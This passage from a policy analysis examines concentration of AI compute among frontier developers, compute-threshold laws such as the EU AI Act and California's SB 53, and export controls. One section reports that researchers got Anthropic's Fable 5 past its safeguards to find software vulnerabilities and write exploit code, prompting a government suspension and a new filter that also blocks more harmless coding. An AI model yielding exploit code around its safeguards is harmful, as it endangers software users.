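Akimitsu finds much higher concentration further up the supply chain. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, scores 4,174, and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor scores 8,100. These bottlenecks constrain both leaders and newcomers, because OpenAI's chips depend on the same few suppliers as Mistral's. They favour the leaders mainly in a shortage, when suppliers are likely to serve customers with large, long-standing orders first.

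### If the leaders keep growing faster

Josh You uses a simple illustration to show how quickly concentration could increase. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. They then grow a third faster than the total, and their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t.

The table starts at the end of 2025 and adds a second case, in which the two companies grow only 10% faster than the world.

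| End of year | A third faster | A tenth faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 22% |
| 2027 | 36% | 24% |
| 2028 | 47% | 27% |
| 2029 | 63% | 29% |
| 2030 | 84% | 32% |

The result depends heavily on a small difference in growth rates, and the evidence for that difference is thin, coming mostly from OpenAI's growth over two years. You calls the calculation naïve and presents it as a reason to expect a change of trend. No company can use more than all the world's compute, so the leaders' growth must eventually slow to the pace at which the industry makes chips. If they reached that limit, the leaders could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world more than doubled its capital spending on AI every year, from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

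The leaders also have less room to grow than the table suggests, because the other three developers want more compute too. If the compute of all five grew a third faster than the world's, from 38 per cent of the total now, they would be using all of it by the spring of 2029. Much of the remaining compute is committed under long contracts, so the leaders would have to outbid its current users or wait.

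Romeo Dean (2025) had predicted a similar shift in *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean expected the leading company's share of world compute to grow from about 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 per cent at the end of 2027, and the five developers' combined share to grow from 21 per cent to about 65 per cent.

So far, events have followed this forecast fairly closely. Dean expected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates 20 million. A steady rise towards Dean's figure for 2027 would have put the five developers' share at about 31 per cent at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 38 per cent. But Dean started from a larger estimate of world compute in 2024, so the shares are not strictly comparable. The forecast also assumed that Google would devote 90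 per cent of its compute to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027, a drastic change for a company that rents out so much of it.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis went further in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI were on course to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028 (The Signal, 2026). In You's faster scenario, they have just under half by the end of 2028.

### Signs from 2026

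Epoch AI last updated its data on compute use in September 2026, but its latest estimates are for December 2025, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect.

The world's AI computing capacity is still growing very fast, though perhaps a little more slowly than before. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total will grow about 2.7-fold that year.

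The two leaders are probably growing faster than that. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute, and since computing power per dollar keeps rising, its capacity should more than triple. Some outside forecasts projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would mean about four times as much compute as a year earlier. If those forecasts are right, the two companies' share will have risen from 18 per cent to about 27 per cent.

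Anthropic's spending is a less reliable measure of its compute, because some of the increase in 2026 went to higher rents rather than more chips.

xAI's position is harder to judge. By the middle of 2026, it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents left for its own use, perhaps 4 per cent of the world's operating compute. The chips it agreed to provide to Google from October would reduce that, while new construction would add to it.

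The H100-equivalent is becoming a less complete measure. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its compute, which grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Newer chips are better at running agents than their peak speeds suggest. A developer with mostly new chips therefore has a larger share of the capacity to serve users than the tables above show.

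### What rose and what fell

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' share of compute owned | 63% (early 2024) | 71% (end of 2025) | Rose |
| Five developers' share of compute used | about 27% (end of 2024) | about 38% (end of 2025) | Rose, by an uncertain amount |
| xAI's share of compute used by the five | 14% (end of 2024) | 10% (end of 2025) | Fell |
| China's official share of compute owned | Higher | just over 5% (end of 2025) | Fell |
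| China's share including smuggling | Unknown | 6.5–13% (end of 2025) | Too uncertain to call |
| HHI for the five developers | 2,195 (end of 2024) | 2,219 (end of 2025) | Too uncertain to call |
| HHI for models released | about 500 (2023) | about 490 (2025) | Little change |

Both predictions of the case for entrenchment have so far come true, for owners and users of compute. But a rising share does not show the cause of the rise. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can increase because efficient firms win customers, and Anthropic's growth fits that description quite well. Its share of the world's compute nearly doubled in 2025 because many more people wanted to pay for Claude and because investors were willing to fund the chips in advance.

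For a newcomer, the amount of compute that the leaders are not using may matter more than the leaders' share of the total. That amount grew about 2.5-fold during 2025, from about 3.9 million to 9.9 million H100-equivalents. Far more chips were therefore available to a start-up that needed a fixed number, at least before the shortage of 2026. But the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about 5-fold a year, so the compute left over was enough for only about half as many frontier training runs as a year earlier.

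## Whether compute rules have kept entrants out

A start-up with enough money to train a frontier model might still hold back because of the law. This is harder to test than the effect of costs, because most laws with compute thresholds are very new.

### The complaint and the reply

Critics of these laws worry mainly about the fixed costs of compliance, which OpenAI can spread over far more revenue than a start-up can. The venture-capital firm a16z, which has invested in Mistral, xAI and Thinking Machines, argues that state AI laws burden even small developers with no ties to those states. Fortune (2026) published a similar complaint in January, citing industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 per cent to the cost of AI systems. But those estimates cover state AI laws in general, including rules for products such as hiring tools, so they are weak evidence about compute thresholds.

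Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, raises a different objection in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), arguing that rules for the most resource-heavy models also affect the start-ups that build products on them. That may be true, but those start-ups are the leaders' customers. A rule that made Claude more expensive would hurt companies that build on Claude and might help companies that compete with it.

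Supporters of compute rules usually reply that high thresholds exempt small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) explains that regulators can use compute to identify the few companies making the largest models and put the burden on those best able to bear it. California's legislature gave the same reason for its law, saying it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

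### What the laws require

| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or a data centre capable of 10^20 FLOP per second | Report to the government | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish reports on new models; report serious incidents; more for companies with revenue above $500 million | From January 2026 |
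| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on California and New York | Adds yearly outside audits for large developers | Audits from 2028 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with compute above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Act exempts open-weight developers from some duties, but only if their models pose no systemic risk. This matters to entrants because many of them release their weights.

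The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with no revenue therefore faces the same maximum as a company with a turnover of €500 million.

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is less burdensome for newcomers than the compute threshold alone suggests. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

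The heavier duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments for each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion but has no known product, so it could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP and still avoid the heavier duties. xAI could not avoid them, because SpaceX's revenue counts towards its total. The law also covers only developers that used the threshold amount of compute themselves, so a start-up that makes small changes to someone else's very large model is exempt. This answers part of Engine's complaint.

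New York moved closer to this approach before its law took effect. The original RAISE Act applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says lawmakers then adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Davis Polk notes that the final version keeps two tiers of duties.

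The United States had no equivalent federal law in August 2026, and KPMG (2026) described the state laws that month as a substitute for one. President Trump's executive order of June 2 created only a voluntary process for companies to work with the government on new models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft bill that month to override state AI laws for three years.

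### What compliance might cost

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature's official analysis of the bill, estimates the law's cost to the state but not to developers. The state's justice department expected to spend about $2 million a year, mostly on eight staff. Developers with the heavier duties face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of the $1.5 billion assumed earlier for a frontier training run.

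As a rough estimate, a developer would spend $15 million a year on compliance if it needed 30 people and paid $500,000 for each, twice what the state expects to pay per head.

| Company | What it spends | $15 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal frontier challenger, 2026 | $8.6 billion a year | 0.2% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | $320 million a year on research compute | 5% |
| Arcee, 2025 | $20 million on its whole range of models | 75% |

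The critics are right that fixed compliance costs would fall hardest on small developers, but Arcee is far below every threshold. Its largest model uses 13 billion parameters for each token, so it would have had to train on about 128 trillion tokens to reach even the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A challenger large enough to reach the frontier would hardly notice the compliance costs. Efficient followers near the European threshold have the most reason to complain, because a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $17 million at DeepSeek's reported speed and rental price.

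Supporters of SB 53 also argued that it requires little beyond what the large developers already do voluntarily. But a newcomer may not have a safety plan or a testing team yet, in which case all of its compliance costs would be new.

Leaders who wanted these laws to protect them from competition might be expected to welcome them, but the evidence that they did is mixed. All eight opponents listed in the California analysis are business associations, and several represent the largest technology companies. OpenAI opposed some earlier state bills but endorsed the Illinois one, which has the strictest audit requirement. Engine reports that OpenAI saw the bill as a way for a few large states to set a standard for the whole country. OpenAI may well prefer one strict standard to many different ones, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it wanted to burden its rivals.

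Not all free-market groups object. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

### Which entrants are above the thresholds

OpenAI used more than 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, and by mid-2025 at least six developers had passed that level: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and two entrants, xAI and Mistral.

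Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. xAI was the first developer to exceed it, with Grok 3, and the leaders have probably done so since without disclosing it.

The table gives rough estimates for five entrants. The Mistral estimate is based on an assumed three months of training for Large 4, and the Moonshot estimate is for Kimi K2 because the training compute of Moonshot's newer models is unknown.

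| Entrant | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Borderline | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Arcee | Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

DeepSeek probably did not limit V4's training to avoid the European compute threshold, although a main run at 97 per cent of the threshold could suggest that it did. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so post-training equal to about 3 per cent of the main run would have taken V4 over it. A company trying to stay below would have left more room. DeepSeek was also short of chips, which is a simpler explanation for why the run was no larger.

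### How a fixed threshold catches followers

If lawmakers keep the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, followers will eventually reach it too. The compute used in DeepSeek's main training run grew about 3-fold between V3 in December 2024 and V4 in April 2026, or about 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek would reach 10^26 FLOP in early 2029. If its compute grew 5-fold a year, like the leaders', it would do so in the autumn of 2027.

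Efficient designs can delay crossing the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A model that uses 49 billion parameters for each token, like V4, would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach it. Caputo cites an estimate that puts the world's stock of text at only about 300 trillion tokens. The developer could train on the same text repeatedly or generate more with models, but it is more likely to cross the threshold through reinforcement learning, which California's law explicitly counts.

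A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $165 million at DeepSeek's reported speed and price. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the same run would cost about $33 million four years later. The compute threshold would then cover companies that are not rich.

California's revenue test deals with much of this problem, since a small company above 10^26 FLOP would have only the lighter duties. The law also requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, so that they continue to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. The department can only recommend that the legislature change them. In Europe, the Commission can adjust the threshold itself, but the Act has no revenue test, so followers depend more on those adjustments.

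The exemption for followers may not be permanent. In SB 53, California's legislature says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass more laws.

### Mistral and xAI on the European rules

Mistral has complained about the European rules but agreed to follow them. In 2023, while governments were still negotiating the AI Act, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that Europe should regulate products rather than the models behind them. In July 2025, he joined the heads of other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Later that month, Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps developers show they comply with the Act.

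xAI signed only one of the code's three chapters, the one on safety and security, and said that other parts of the rules would harm innovation. The safety chapter is the one for models that pose systemic risks, and the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to smaller models as well. So xAI accepted the commitments linked to the compute threshold and rejected those that had nothing to do with it.

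Elon Musk had also supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to include a means of shutting them down and to submit to outside audits. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), Engine expected SB 53 to add much less cost and uncertainty than SB 1047 would have.

These positions are weak evidence about the burden on an ordinary start-up. Musk had warned about dangerous AI long before he founded xAI, and he could easily afford compliance staff. Mistral may have signed because European governments are among its customers. Still, the threshold did not cause either company to stop training large models or leave the European market.

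### Most entrants came before the duties

The entry of xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot is very little evidence that compute rules do no harm, because all four were established before the rules took effect. They were founded in 2023 and had competitive models by July 2025. The European duties began that August, and California's began the following January.

The revoked American order is a slightly better test. It was in force while xAI built Colossus, whose first 100,000 H100s could do almost exactly 10^20 operations per second in the 16-bit format. xAI probably also did most of the training for Grok 3, which took more than 10^26 FLOP, before the order ended in January 2025. So an entrant reached the order's thresholds and carried on. But the order mainly required companies to report their activities, which is much less of a burden than complying with the European rules.

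Companies have also continued to enter since the newer duties began. AMI started in Paris a few months after the European duties took effect, and Mirendil and Discovery Loop followed in 2026. The rules therefore did not deter every founder and investor, but none of the three companies is known to have trained a model large enough to be covered.

Even the earlier period is an imperfect comparison, because EU governments and lawmakers agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, which could have deterred a cautious founder well before the duties applied.

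A better test would be whether models cluster just below a threshold. If developers were avoiding the rule, one would expect unusually many models just below 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just above it, rather than a smooth change in numbers. Economists use this method to study how people respond to tax bands. It would be hard to apply here because estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to blur any cluster. For the test to work, developers would have to disclose their compute to regulators, who could then publish the distribution.

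Researchers could also compare when entrants release their models in different places. If entrants that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP released them in America months before Europe, while entrants that used less compute released theirs everywhere at once, the threshold would be a plausible cause of the delay. Researchers would need to rule out the effects of other laws. Meta kept some Llama models out of Europe in 2024, for example, but its main dispute there was about personal data.

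Both tests would still leave out would-be founders who never started a company. Interviews with investors might help, although investors who dislike a law have a reason to exaggerate how many companies it prevented.

### Export controls on Chinese entrants

The clearest evidence that rules have held entrants back comes from China, where American export controls deny developers the best chips, whatever they are willing to pay. These controls target a country's access to hardware, not developers who use more than a certain amount of compute.

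The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3. The government blocked sales of the H800 a year after the first restrictions. The H20, which followed, has only about 15 per cent of an H100's peak speed, so a developer would need around 670,000 of them to match the peak speed of xAI's first cluster. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licences to sell the much more powerful H200 case by case. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, nearly all the Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with the controls have gone to Chinese companies.

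The controls could also have affected newcomers elsewhere. In January 2025, Caputo explains, the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers and capped most countries outside the closest US allies at 50,000 advanced chips unless buyers met strict security conditions. xAI's first cluster had twice that many. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His claim is harder to doubt now that DeepSeek has raised about $23 billion, enough at Epoch AI's prices for roughly 0.6 gigawatts of data centres, as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2024. DeepSeek has to work with Huawei to make up for chips it cannot buy, which is good evidence that the rules, and not only the cost, are holding it back.

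Yet the controls have not stopped Chinese entrants from following the leaders. In 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot still released models only about two to eight months behind. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that US export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

Export controls on chips may fail to stop the technology from spreading to China but still keep Chinese developers from taking the lead. These developers have also had ways around the controls, including smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and the outputs of American models, so their success shows that the controls can be evaded. We don't know how close they would be to the leaders if they could buy as many chips as they wanted, and the shortage should matter more as the leaders' training runs grow.

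Chinese developers may find it harder to rent chips abroad. The Commerce Department concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software does not count as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress is considering a bill that would let the department control remote access to restricted technology. If it passed, the government could stop Chinese developers from using advanced chips in other countries, even though the chips never cross a border.

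### The suspension of Fable

In June 2026, the US government used export controls against one of the leaders, Anthropic. On June 9, the company had released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an order on June 12 to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at once, so it cut off everyone.

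The order had nothing to do with how much compute Anthropic had used. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed nothing dangerous. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could all write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is correct, the government withdrew a leader's model because of something an entrant's model could also do.

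On June 26, the government let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable was available worldwide again on July 1.

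OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 before offering it more widely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

It is unclear whether the order to Anthropic was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented and reports that an Anthropic customer, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn it.

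### Whether limits on leaders help followers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks such delays threaten the leaders' finances. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink, so every week of delay shortens that period. He adds that nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies the government approves.

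Ball had an interest in the argument, since he was joining OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But people with very different politics accept the premise that frontier models lose their value within months. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) also accepts it, and concludes that the companies may never be reliably profitable.

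Suppose a leader has six months to recover $1.5 billion before a follower matches its model, and earns the money at an even rate. It needs about $8.2 million a day, so a 19-day suspension like Fable's costs it about $156 million and takes up a tenth of the six months. If the follower is only 64 days behind, the suspension takes up nearly a third of the lead. By comparison, the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

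The example probably overstates Anthropic's loss, because it could still sell its other models. Ball's argument also depends on how followers catch up. If they rely on their own research, they keep working during the suspension and the leader loses that time. If they rely on distillation, they have to wait until the model is available, so the leader's advantage starts later but may last just as long.

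Followers can also gain when the government restricts the leaders' models. The suspension strengthened Mistral's case for models that customers control themselves. But a start-up such as Mirendil, which uses the leaders' models in its own research, loses a useful tool.

Such limits would be less helpful to an entrant close to the lead. The same order would have been much more dangerous for a start-up with only one product. Anthropic also doubled the staff working on Fable's safeguards before the launch. Afterwards, it promised a team to monitor reported weaknesses around the clock, staff to work with government testers, and a large amount of compute for the government's tests and research. The company wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. If the government made these promises a condition of release, a newcomer would have to pay for similar work just as it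 was about to challenge the leaders, and that could cost far more than the reports California requires.
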